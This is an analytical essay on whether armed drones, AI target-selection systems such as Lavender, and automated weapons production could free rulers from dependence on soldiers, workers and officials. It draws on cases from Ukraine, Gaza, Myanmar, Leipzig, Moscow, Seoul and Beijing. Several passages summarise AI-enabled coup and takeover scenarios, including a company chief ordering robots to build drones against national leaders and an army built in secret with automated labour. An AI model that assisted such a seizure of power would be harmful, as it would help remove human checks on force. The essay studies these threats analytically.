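There are few publicly known cases in which a drone may have selected its own target and killed someone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report on a one-off Ukrainian test two years earlier. A manufacturer said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the story as unconfirmed in August. McAuliffe points out that the drones were reportedly pre-programmed, so they may not have selected any targets. Even if they did, an order to attack everything makes selection easy, because the software doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

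Investigators have found more physical evidence about a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises an investigation by the New York Times. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks selected the final target. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded beside it.

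Much of the evidence of autonomy comes from similar drones. They had no antennas for remote control, and investigators found code on a small onboard computer that showed which kinds of object the software was meant to attack. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, notes that missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone can also follow a programmed route. The code is better evidence. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the article's American source that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed.

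Reports differ on whether to call Russian drones fully autonomous. Semafor used the term in its headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), while McAuliffe describes the same attack as partly autonomous because people chose the petrol station. CSIS's 2026 paper says in one place that no country has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" refers only to selecting and attacking the final target.

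According to McAuliffe, V2U drones from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. This protects them from jamming, but it also means that nobody could have called one back after launch. An army can accept that when it attacks a fuel depot, but it makes the drones a worse tool of coercion, because a threat works only if people believe that the ruler making it will stop when they give in.

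### Lavender

A machine can also select targets without being near a weapon. CSIS's 2026 paper argues that the official US definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that chooses what other systems attack. The best-known software of roughly this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to help select targets from surveillance of the whole population.

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, revealed the Lavender system in +972 Magazine (2024), citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and the list of targets at one point had as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the scores reportedly included some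 civil defence workers, which would have raised the scores of other civil defence workers.

In a passage of the report that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer said that the people checking targets often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. They knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. The Conversation describes a third system, called Where's Daddy?, that reportedly tracked the people on the list and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

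At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake, and checking whether each target was male would have caught only the women among them. The 10% must refer to errors on the list rather than in the whole population, because wrongly flagging 10% of Gaza's roughly two million people would have produced a list of around 200,000 names.

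The Israeli military denied using an AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. According to The Washington Times (2024), it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said its orders require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Such an order doesn't show how carefully analysts checked the targets, so the military's reply and the officers' account of the checks could both be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, says outsiders can't fully test the reports without access to the systems, but the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

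If the officers are right, Lavender removed much of the work of deciding whom to attack, and with it most of the chances for an analyst to object. People still carried out the attacks. The attacks were also far from selective. A bomb that kills a man at home usually kills others too, so staying out of Hamas does little to protect someone who lives next door to a target. Abraham reported that the army had authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a single senior Hamas official.

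### Whether drones could control a city

Forethought imagines robots and drones that fully replace soldiers and obey one person, and Amodei imagines swarms that follow every citizen. Following everyone would be wasteful. A small quadcopter flies for about half an hour, so if its battery takes an hour to charge, watching one person around the clock requires at least three drones. A country of 100 million people would need at least 300 million drones, even though most of its people already carry phones that transmit their location. It would make more sense for a ruler to track people through their phones and send drones only where he wanted to use force.

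Drones can terrorise people. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had been attacking civilians for months in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river from Russian troops. They had killed almost 150 people, many of them on foot or in cars, and the commission called the killings crimes against humanity. Many residents left or stayed indoors. But Russia did not gain control of the city, and Ukrainian authorities kept running it and hung anti-drone nets over some streets. The case is weaker evidence about whether drones would help a government control people by giving them orders and sparing those who obey, because the Russian operators were not trying to govern Kherson.

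Israel's experience in Gaza supports the same conclusion. Israel controlled the air and had extensive surveillance of the population, but it still sent in large numbers of ground troops. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas gunmen soon reappeared in areas those troops had left.

From 1922, Britain tried to control Iraq mainly from the air. The Royal Air Force was in charge of security, and its eight squadrons bombed villages that rebelled or refused to pay taxes. This cost much less than a large garrison, but it also required officers on the ground to find out which villages to threaten, and thousands of locally recruited troops. AI analysts might now do much of the officers' work, but the troops would be harder to replace.

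Arrests still require people, because somebody has to search a prisoner, take him away and guard him. In CSIS's 2025 report, a captured Russian soldier says he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered, when he finally saw Ukrainians. The robots that Weber expects to arrest dissidents in China only support human security staff for now. A quadcopter can't force a locked door, search a flat for documents or hold a television station against people who walk in. Stairwells and closed windows also obstruct it, and walls weaken its radio signal.

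A ruler might get around this by ordering people to report to the police and threatening to kill those who don't. That could work on individuals he can find. It would be much less useful against a general strike, because he would need the people he threatened back at work. He would also need staff for the prisons.

### Battlefields and streets

Some of the problems that limit drones in war matter less when a government uses them at home. Protesters rarely own jammers, which a government can outlaw. It can also keep its drones close to where it will use them, choose a day with good weather and make phone companies help it find people. Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told NPR that an army that keeps humans in its decisions will lose to one whose machines decide in microseconds. Police facing a crowd are not under that pressure, so they have less justification for removing humans from decisions.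 But they may inherit weapons that an army developed under it.

People without an army have also found cheap defences. The farmers in Haryana flew kites to bring down the police drones. The Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun hanging plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise their shape. Masks and umbrellas could make it harder for a drone to pick one person out of a crowd. These defences would not stop a government willing to kill at random, but they would make targeted force less precise.

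Recognising targets is also harder in domestic repression than in war. The Lupynis software looks for types of object, such as tanks and light armoured vehicles, and tanks of the same model look much alike. A ruler who wants to punish an organiser needs software that can distinguish her from people who look like her, from above and in poor light. If the software makes the false matches that are usual in searches for rare targets, he will kill loyal people, and that mistake is much harder to correct than a wrongly cancelled passport.

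Armed drones are better suited to stopping people from moving than to making them do things. RAND says each side in Ukraine can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. A government could use that ability to close a border, enforce a curfew or keep crowds away from a palace with far fewer guards. In everyday policing, drones would mostly help existing officers, for example by showing them where the organisers are standing in a crowd.

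Drones are most effective against vehicles on open roads. This ability to stop movement might matter most in a coup, where the plotters have to keep other units from intervening. A faction with enough drones might hold off much larger forces while it took over the government. Loyal units would have drones too, though, so the outcome could depend on which side had more and could replace its losses faster.

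## Producing weapons with little human labour

An army can replace lost drones only as fast as workers build them, and those workers could strike, leak information or quit. Automated production, meaning the design and manufacture of goods with little or no human labour, would also free a ruler from depending on most of these workers. As of 2026, no country is known to build armed drones this way. Assembling a small drone already takes so few workers that a government would gain little by replacing them with robots. Its drone supply depends much more on its budget and on parts makers, many of them in China.

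### From design to raw materials

Drone production has five stages: design, parts, assembly, testing, and the supply of energy and materials. Software does a growing share of the design work. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and drones also need code for their guidance software. Design can also be very fast. The American company Swarm Defense developed a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a competition in November 2026, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*.

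Hardware still needs engineers, and Ukraine doesn't have enough of them. Manufacturers there often have only a few weeks to modify a drone. iDNES.cz's *Ukrajinské zbrojovky brzdí nedostatek odborníků. Firmy hledají i mezi důchodci*, a Czech summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists hardware developers, radio and antenna specialists, and chemists who work with explosives as the hardest people to hire. One company lost its head of production to a competitor that tripled his salary and paid for his housing. A ruler would find these people much harder to replace than assembly workers.

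Machines already do most of the work of making parts. Automated lines place components on circuit boards, and large plants make battery cells with few workers relative to their output. People maintain the machines, set them up for new products and deal with faults. A government that assembles its own drones from imported parts doesn't employ these people and can't order them to work.

Drone assembly is still largely manual. Fox News' *'A new kind of war'* describes hidden Ukrainian workshops where former students and office workers put drones together at tables. The head of one manufacturer said it makes about 1,000 a week. Vyriy, a larger company, has divided the job into small steps. An employee told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Больше дронов за те же деньги*, that under older methods a drone might get two minutes of work and then wait two hours for the next step. Vyriy's workers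 now pass each drone directly to the next person, so the company has less money tied up in half-finished drones. New workers also learn faster because each has less to learn. According to iDNES.cz, Vyriy can teach people with no experience the basic skills in a few weeks.

Robots could probably do much more of this work. The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 and says it can make ten million phones a year, around the clock, with hardly any production workers. Drones have many similar parts, but a drone at the front may need a new radio next month because the enemy has learned to jam the old one, whereas a phone model stays much the same for a year. Teaching workers a new step is usually easier than rebuilding an automated line. A government that wanted drones to use against its own unarmed citizens would face fewer countermeasures, so it could keep one design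 for longer and automate more of the assembly.

Automatic equipment can do some of the testing, such as checking a circuit board or a motor, without anyone flying the drone. But armies still want to see a drone fly. In the second round of the Pentagon's drone competition, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukrainian manufacturers told the news agency РБК-Україна that changing a single part often means new trials, modified software and adjustments to the production process (*Виробники зброї назвали головний дефіцит для українського ОПК*).

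Supplying energy and materials takes the fewest people per drone but some of the largest buildings. Drone workshops use little electricity, but plants that make aluminium, carbon fibre and battery cells use a lot. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia's secret drone math* that leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply another 28,000 drone bodies a year. The documents suggest the plant could raise Russia's output of long-range drones of the Iranian Shahed type by 78%, though not until 2029.

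### What the four largest programmes deliver

Officials announce drone production targets much more often than they publish deliveries, and many of the figures for Russia come from Ukraine, its enemy. The table separates targets from deliveries as far as the evidence allows.

| Country | Built or delivered | Planned or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million in 2025; on course for 5–6 million in 2026 | Over 7 million in 2026; 20 million a year if allies pay |
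| Russia | 1.2–1.8 million a year, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to a Ukrainian broadcaster |
| China | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian | No comparable published target |
| United States, Pentagon programme only | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | 340,000 by January 2028 |

Most of the figures for Ukraine, Russia and China come from TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. 24 Канал gives a conflicting figure for Russia. It says that Russia's plan for 2026 is 3 million more FPV drones than it made in 2025, which would put 2025 production at about 4 million, at least twice the intelligence estimate. The two sources may count different types of drone, but Ukrainian sources also have reasons to belittle Russian industry and to warn their allies about it. The Chinese figure counts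 only finished drones, not the motors and cameras that China sells to both sides.

Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the procurement agency of Ukraine's defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The whole industry can't have grown that much, because 3.7 times 4 million would be almost 15 million drones. More likely, the agency now buys drones that other parts of the state or volunteers used to pay for.

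The American programme, Drone Dominance, shows most clearly how far deliveries can lag behind plans. Under the original plan of December 2025, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases*, the Pentagon would spend $1 billion in four phases. The first phase was for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, delivered by July 2026, and the last was for 150,000 at about $2,300 each. Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that by late August the programme's own tracker showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered. Only three of eleven companies had finished, and some delivered drones were still waiting for inspection.

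The Pentagon has nevertheless kept ordering drones. It planned to buy about 60,000 after the second round of its drone competition, and Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports orders for 14,000 from Neros, a company founded by competitive drone racers in 2023, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. The target price for later phases has risen to about $3,000 per drone, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* shows that about 24,000 were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were attack drones.

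Drone prices vary widely by type. An ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone costs around $500. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in 2025 that Russia was paying about $70,000 for each of its Shahed-type drones, which carry a much larger warhead and fly hundreds of kilometres.

### How many workers 100,000 drones need

Suppose a government wants 100,000 drones at $1,000 each, and each takes five hours to assemble. The drones cost $100 million. The number of assembly workers is

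workers = drones × hours per drone ÷ hours one person works in a year.

With 1,800 working hours in a year, that makes 100,000 × 5 ÷ 1,800, or about 280 people.

Companies rarely publish both their output and their headcount, so real figures for labour hours are hard to find. A rough estimate is possible for a German-Ukrainian joint venture near Munich. RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine’s Drones* reports that it employs around 60 people, most of whom work 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week. At 11 hours a day and 48 weeks a year, they would work about 190,000 hours in total. If the plant reaches its founders' announced target of 10,000 drones a year, each drone would take about 19 hours of work. At that rate, making 100,000 drones a year would take about 1,060 people working normal hours.

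This estimate is probably too high for a simple attack drone. The headcount seems to include managers and engineers, the plant was still starting up, and its product is a reusable four-kilogram quadcopter. But if the plant misses its target, each drone would take longer.

American prices and an assumed wage of $30 an hour give the following costs for 100,000 drones.

| Price per drone | Source of the price | Total cost | Assembly wages at 5 hours | Assembly wages at 19 hours |
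|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | First phase | $500 million | 3% of the price | 11% |
| $3,000 | Later target | $300 million | 5% | 19% |
| $2,300 | Original final-phase target | $230 million | 7% | 25% |

American manufacturers therefore have some reason to automate, especially if the Pentagon holds them to its lowest price. The incentive is weaker in Ukraine, where an assembly worker might cost $5 an hour and five hours of work would add only $25 to the cost of each weapon.

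The number of workers needed affects a ruler's dependence on people more than their wages do. A government that already pays tens of thousands of soldiers and police can find 300 or even 1,000 people to assemble drones, and if they walk out, it can train others within weeks. Replacing them with robots would add little to its power. A small group planning a coup would gain more from using robots, because each worker might tell somebody about the plan.

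Building drones on a national scale takes thousands of workers. If each drone took five hours to assemble, Ukraine would need between 14,000 and 17,000 assembly workers to build its 5 to 6 million drones, and at 19 hours each it would need up to 63,000. The real number is not public, but Ukrainian officials said in 2024 that the country's entire arms industry employed about 300,000 people. Russia's main plant for Shahed-type drones, in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, has recruited teenagers from its own technical college and young women from Africa, many of whom didn't know they would be making weapons. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, employs about 14,000 people, but many of them design or sell drones rather than build them. The American arms company Anduril announced about 4,000 jobs for a new drone and missile factory in Ohio, so it expected to need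 many workers even in a new plant with modern machinery.

### Parts, materials and money

A drone manufacturer needs motors, batteries, chips and cameras as well as labour. In *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?*, Kullab (2026) reports that almost 90% of the parts in Vyriy's attack drones came from China three years ago, and that its founder says 70% to 80% are now made in Ukraine. China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But many of the parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were probably made in China. Ukrainian workers also assemble batteries from imported cells and build motors with imported magnets, so a part made in Ukraine may still depend on Chinese factories.

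Thermal cameras, which let a drone see people and vehicles at night, are among the hardest parts to replace. They need lenses and infrared sensors that Ukraine can't make, and the lenses use germanium, which China has in abundance. A camera developer told Kullab that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, only 15% of the estimated 4 million Ukraine needs.

An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. With a 60% increase, the $1,000 drone in the example would cost $1,600, and $100 million would buy 62,500 drones instead of 100,000. The extra $600 per drone is far more than automating assembly could save. The executive buys Chinese parts himself, so he may be overstating how hard it would be to stop, but American experience supports him.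 US law bars the Pentagon's suppliers from using most Chinese components, and Roblin says the shortage of permitted parts probably caused the late deliveries.

The Pentagon knew about this shortage and wanted its orders to encourage American companies to make more parts. This may work, since the rule against Chinese parts is a political choice and motors can be built elsewhere, but it will take time. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) describes an exemption that Ukraine reportedly secured from the European Union to keep buying Chinese drone components. Ukrainian manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that they are also short of optical-fibre cable, which some drones trail behind them so that nobody can jam the signal. Ukraine doesn't make the cable, and data centres are competing for the same supply.

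Money limits production as well. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) attributes that capacity to more than 160 companies, citing the country's security council. This is how many drones the companies could build if somebody paid for them. An army major interviewed in 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) said that industry could build the planned 7 million but that it was unclear whether Ukraine would have the money to order them. Money is a severe constraint for a poor country at war, but a rich government could buy 100,000 cheap drones for about the price of one fighter jet.

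### Building an army in secret

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group could build its own military force instead of seizing an existing one. The paper notes that nobody can currently build up serious military force quickly or secretly, because it takes many people a long time. AI might make this faster, since a single AI project could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It might also make it easier to hide. If machines did both the thinking and the manual work, weapons could go from design to delivery with no human workers to expose the plan.

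Forethought suggests that a head of state or a senior officer could misuse military procurement to build a personal guard. It also suggests that the head of an AI company could first dominate ordinary industry with harmless-looking factories and general-purpose robots, then convert them to military use when challenged. In Forethought's scenario, a government tries to break up such a company, and the company's chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that disable the country's leaders.

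Cheap robot labour makes this more plausible. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run today, and that this could fall below $1 once companies make robots in large numbers. If robots worked as fast as people, 19 hours of assembly would cost $342 today and less than $19 at the lower rate. The current hourly cost is well above Ukrainian wages, and today's robots are slower and clumsier than people. A plotter might still pay the higher price, because fewer workers could then expose the plot.

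Automating assembly would not hide the purchase of parts. Building 100,000 quadcopters would take 400,000 motors, and fitting each drone with a thermal camera would take a sixth of Europe's annual sensor output. A sensor manufacturer would notice an order that large and want to know who the buyer was. The motors would attract less attention, since Ukraine alone probably uses around 20 million a year, mostly bought through intermediaries. The plotter could avoid suppliers by making everything himself, but he would need mines, chemical plants and chip factories, which are harder to hide than a drone workshop.

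Large factories are hard to hide too. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) describes satellite images of five new halls at Alabuga, and the plans for the carbon-fibre plant leaked, even though Russia has strong reasons to keep its arms industry secret. But factories can be hidden. *Sky News рассказал о секретном подземном заводе ВСУ, где производят БПЛА* (Петрова, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, relays a British television report from an underground Ukrainian plant that makes more than 200 drones a day. At that rate, one plant would need about 500 days to build 100,000. The plant had a government to pay for it and protect it, and the reporter got in because Ukraine wanted the publicity. Ukraine hides the plant's location from Russia, but Ukrainian officials know that it exists, while a coup plotter would have to hide his factory from his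 own state.

Explosives are an even harder problem for a private plotter. Most countries require licences to make, store or transport them, and inspectors count the stocks. Explosives are scarce even for governments. Ukraine imports some types, and the United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s. The US Army awarded a contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky in November 2024 and expected the work to take until 2028. Very advanced AI might shorten the design work, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and equipment to arrive.

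All these obstacles are much greater for a company than for a head of state, who can grant his own licences and classify his own factories. He may not even need a secret factory, because a programme that openly buys 200,000 drones for national defence provides the weapons, and a would-be dictator only has to get control of enough of them. Forethought's first route, through procurement, is therefore more realistic with present technology than its second, which requires robots that can run most of an industrial economy.

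### The Industrial Explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine whether and how soon such an economy is possible. They argue that once AI can do all intellectual work, physical production will also speed up, although more slowly than AI itself. They call their work rough.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to increase production in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through an earpiece that talks an untrained person through each step. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and organisations about three times as well run, while twice as many people did manual work. Together these multiply to twelve, which they round to a roughly tenfold increase in output. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. They estimate that with current physical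 technology, the robots and their factories could build a copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage, which is much more speculative, is nanotechnology, very small machines that assemble things from tiny pieces.

Binder reaches a similar figure by another method. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast American industry could expand if labour were free and it put its output into building more industry. In Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he estimates that it would double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He doesn't think scarce raw materials would stop this growth.

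Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. At that rate, output would grow tenfold in ten years. If it doubled every year instead, it would grow about a thousandfold. Epoch AI expects that output can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open. Humanoid robots also need high-precision reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement at a joint. The present supply of reducers would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output.

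Ukraine's drones offer some evidence that physical production can grow this fast. The country doubled its output without help from robots, from nearly two million drones in 2024 to about four million in 2025. But its manufacturers relied on existing Chinese parts factories, and growth slowed in 2026 even though demand did not. The United States has more money and better AI than Ukraine, yet its suppliers couldn't deliver 22,320 drones on time. An industrial explosion would have to expand every part of the supply chain at once, including inputs that get little attention until they run short.

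Davidson and Hadshar could still be right, because they assume AI that can solve such problems much faster than people can. But their estimates are a poor guide to the next few years of drone production. These problems also matter less than one might expect for a single government that wants more coercive power. If 1,000 people can assemble 100,000 drones a year, so can a few thousand competent robots. That is under 1% of the number of robots that Epoch AI thinks the current supply of gearboxes allows. The first fully automated drone factory could open decades before the economy is fully automated.

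If the explosion did happen, it might favour dictators. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to advanced AI. Such countries can clear land and approve power stations without much regard for the people who live nearby. But they can also misdirect huge investments because nobody dares to tell the leader that a project is failing, so the advantage is far from certain.

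### Cheap drones on both sides

Rebels can also afford a weapon that costs $500. One could argue that drones therefore spread power more widely, as handguns did, and that a ruler who relied on them would soon face opponents who had them too. Myanmar is the best test of this so far, because both sides in its civil war have used drones heavily.

The army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021 and shot protesters, and many young people joined armed groups. These groups had no aircraft, so volunteers with technical skills adapted commercial and agricultural drones, often with instructions and parts they found online. In October 2023, an alliance of three ethnic armies launched an offensive in the north-east. Its drones bombed isolated army posts, many of which surrendered, and by August 2024 the alliance had taken Lashio, a city with a regional military headquarters.

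The junta then copied its opponents. It bought large numbers of Chinese drones, created specialist drone units and used jammers against the rebels' drones. In October 2025, the army retook Kyaukme, a town on the main road to China, in about three weeks, according to the BBC. The rebels had needed months to capture it. Drones were only one reason, and their effect can't be separated from that of the others. The junta had begun to conscript young men in 2024, and it still had jets. China also shut border crossings, restricted supplies to the rebels and pressured one of the ethnic armies, which gave Lashio back in April 2025.

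The rebels gained most while they had drones and the army had few, and they lost much of this advantage once the army bought its own. An opposition can adopt a new weapon faster than a state because it has fewer procedures and more to lose. But a state that survives the surprise can buy more drones, train more operators and import jammers legally.

Scale helps the state most when the fighting uses up drones quickly and both sides depend on the same suppliers. China can then influence the outcome by deciding whose orders to fill. Ukraine already worries about this, even though it has rich allies. Russia depends even more on Chinese parts, Kullab reports, but doesn't have to fear that China will favour its enemy. President Zelensky told an interviewer that China leans only slightly towards Russia, but that for a country of China's size, "'slightly' means a lot". A rebel group without powerful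 allies is far more exposed than Ukraine.

Large numbers of attack drones help a state less when it has a lot to protect. A government has to guard barracks, refineries, power lines and ministers every day, while its opponents can choose one target and wait. A few dozen drones can do damage that far exceeds their cost, and buying another 100,000 attack drones won't stop them. The state needs defences at each site, which explains why the Pentagon sent so many more anti-drone systems than attack drones to the Middle East. Such attacks can weaken a ruler, but they don't give his opponents control of a city, just as Russia's drones didn't give it control of Kherson.

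Myanmar's rebels also had mountains, borders and territory that the army didn't control, where they could build workshops and train. Opponents of a government in a closely watched capital have none of these. They would have to order parts that the state can trace and test drones where the neighbours can hear them, and flying one would give the police a reason to treat a peaceful movement as an armed one. Cheap drones are therefore more useful to opponents who have already escaped the state's control than to the unarmed citizens whom a ruler would most often want to coerce.

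## Refusal by soldiers, police and officials

Unarmed crowds have sometimes defeated governments with large armies, usually because some of the government's soldiers, police or officials didn't do what it wanted. A few openly refused an order. Others delayed, for example by driving slowly or asking for the order in writing, which is safer than open refusal because they can later claim to have obeyed. Officials have also leaked plans to reporters or members of parliament. Defection, in which a person or whole unit joins the other side, is the most dramatic form of refusal and probably the rarest.

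Soldiers, police and officials sometimes refuse orders, but a machine built to obey would not. How much a ruler would gain from such machines depends on how much these refusals have limited rulers until now.

### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, the East German government had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready for the weekly Monday demonstration in Leipzig, and the city's hospitals had stocked extra blood. Some militiamen didn't report for duty. About 70,000 demonstrators came. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over the city's loudspeakers without Berlin's approval. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, to ask for a decision. Krenz didn't call back until the crowd had marched around the city centre, and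 by then Hackenberg had told the police to hold back. Apparently nobody had to refuse an order to fire, because officials at each level avoided giving one. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, held out in the parliament building in Moscow. One major brought a few tanks over to his side, and officers of a KGB commando unit objected to storming the building. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of what happened next. The plotters had much more force than Yeltsin, but his supporters spread a rumour that soldiers were deserting in large numbers. This rumour, more than the few real defections, made the plotters almost certain that their troops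 would disobey, and they cancelled the attack at the last moment.

### Seoul, December 2024

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. The Constitutional Court found that he told army commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, according to Korea Pro's translation of the ruling, *Full text* (2025). Police blocked the entrances and some soldiers broke windows to get in, but enough lawmakers reached the chamber, some by climbing walls. At about 1 a.m., 190 of them voted unanimously to lift martial law, which ended within six hours of its declaration, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The court found that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military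 and police".

Much of this passivity consisted of delay. The Korea Times (2024) reports that a counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop because he thought his orders were unlawful. It also quotes a lawmaker who said soldiers removed no servers from the National Election Commission because they resisted passively. According to Herald Business, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had pushed back against an order to remove lawmakers and had told later units to wait short of a bridge to the Assembly.

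Cho's case also shows how hard it is to say afterwards who refused. The defence ministry decorated him in September 2025 for refusing illegal orders. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that special prosecutors charged him in August 2026 with taking part in the insurrection, because he had helped deploy troops to the Assembly, and argued that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders". Both accounts could be true of an officer who carried out one order and stalled on the next.

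The most senior officers did much less to stop Yoon. In September 2026, a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yoon's plan depended on lower-ranking soldiers and officers, whom he had not won over.

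Amnesty argues that the South Korean soldiers held back because they remembered the trials over Gwangju, where paratroopers killed well over a hundred people during an uprising in 1980. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* adds that the soldiers had grown up with films and novels about such events. Neither cites evidence of what the soldiers were thinking, but the contrast with 1980, when the same army killed civilians, suggests that refusal depends on soldiers' expectations as well as their conscience.

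South Korea is trying to make refusal safer. In April 2026, an appeals court ruled that officials don't have to follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). By June, the defence ministry was reviewing rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang, 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

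### Beijing, June 1989

Chinese soldiers and officers also refused orders in 1989, but too few to change the outcome. When troops first tried to enter Beijing on 20 May, crowds blocked the roads and argued with the soldiers, and the army pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, declined to lead his men into the city. The leadership had him arrested and later imprisoned, replaced him, and brought in units from across the country, perhaps 200,000 soldiers in all.

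On the night of 3 June, the 38th Group Army led the advance without Xu and fired on the crowds. Troops killed at least several hundred people and possibly more than 2,000. One divisional commander reportedly kept his men outside the centre by pretending that his radio didn't work. This did not change the outcome, because the leadership had many other units.

In 1989, China's leaders had two weeks between their first and second attempts to send troops into central Beijing, which was enough time to replace a general and find units that would shoot. President Yoon of South Korea had only a few hours after he declared martial law in 2024. Soldiers who delay protect people only if somebody else can use the time better than the ruler can. In Seoul, lawmakers used it to vote to end martial law, and the army respected the vote.

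### Counting defections

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) tried to measure how much defection matters by studying 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected than when they did not.

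The 46-fold increase can only be in the odds of success, because a 30% probability can't be multiplied by 46. A campaign with a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying those by 46 gives 138 to 7, or a 95% chance. In their 2011 book of the same name, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of causing defections, much higher than the smallest campaigns had.

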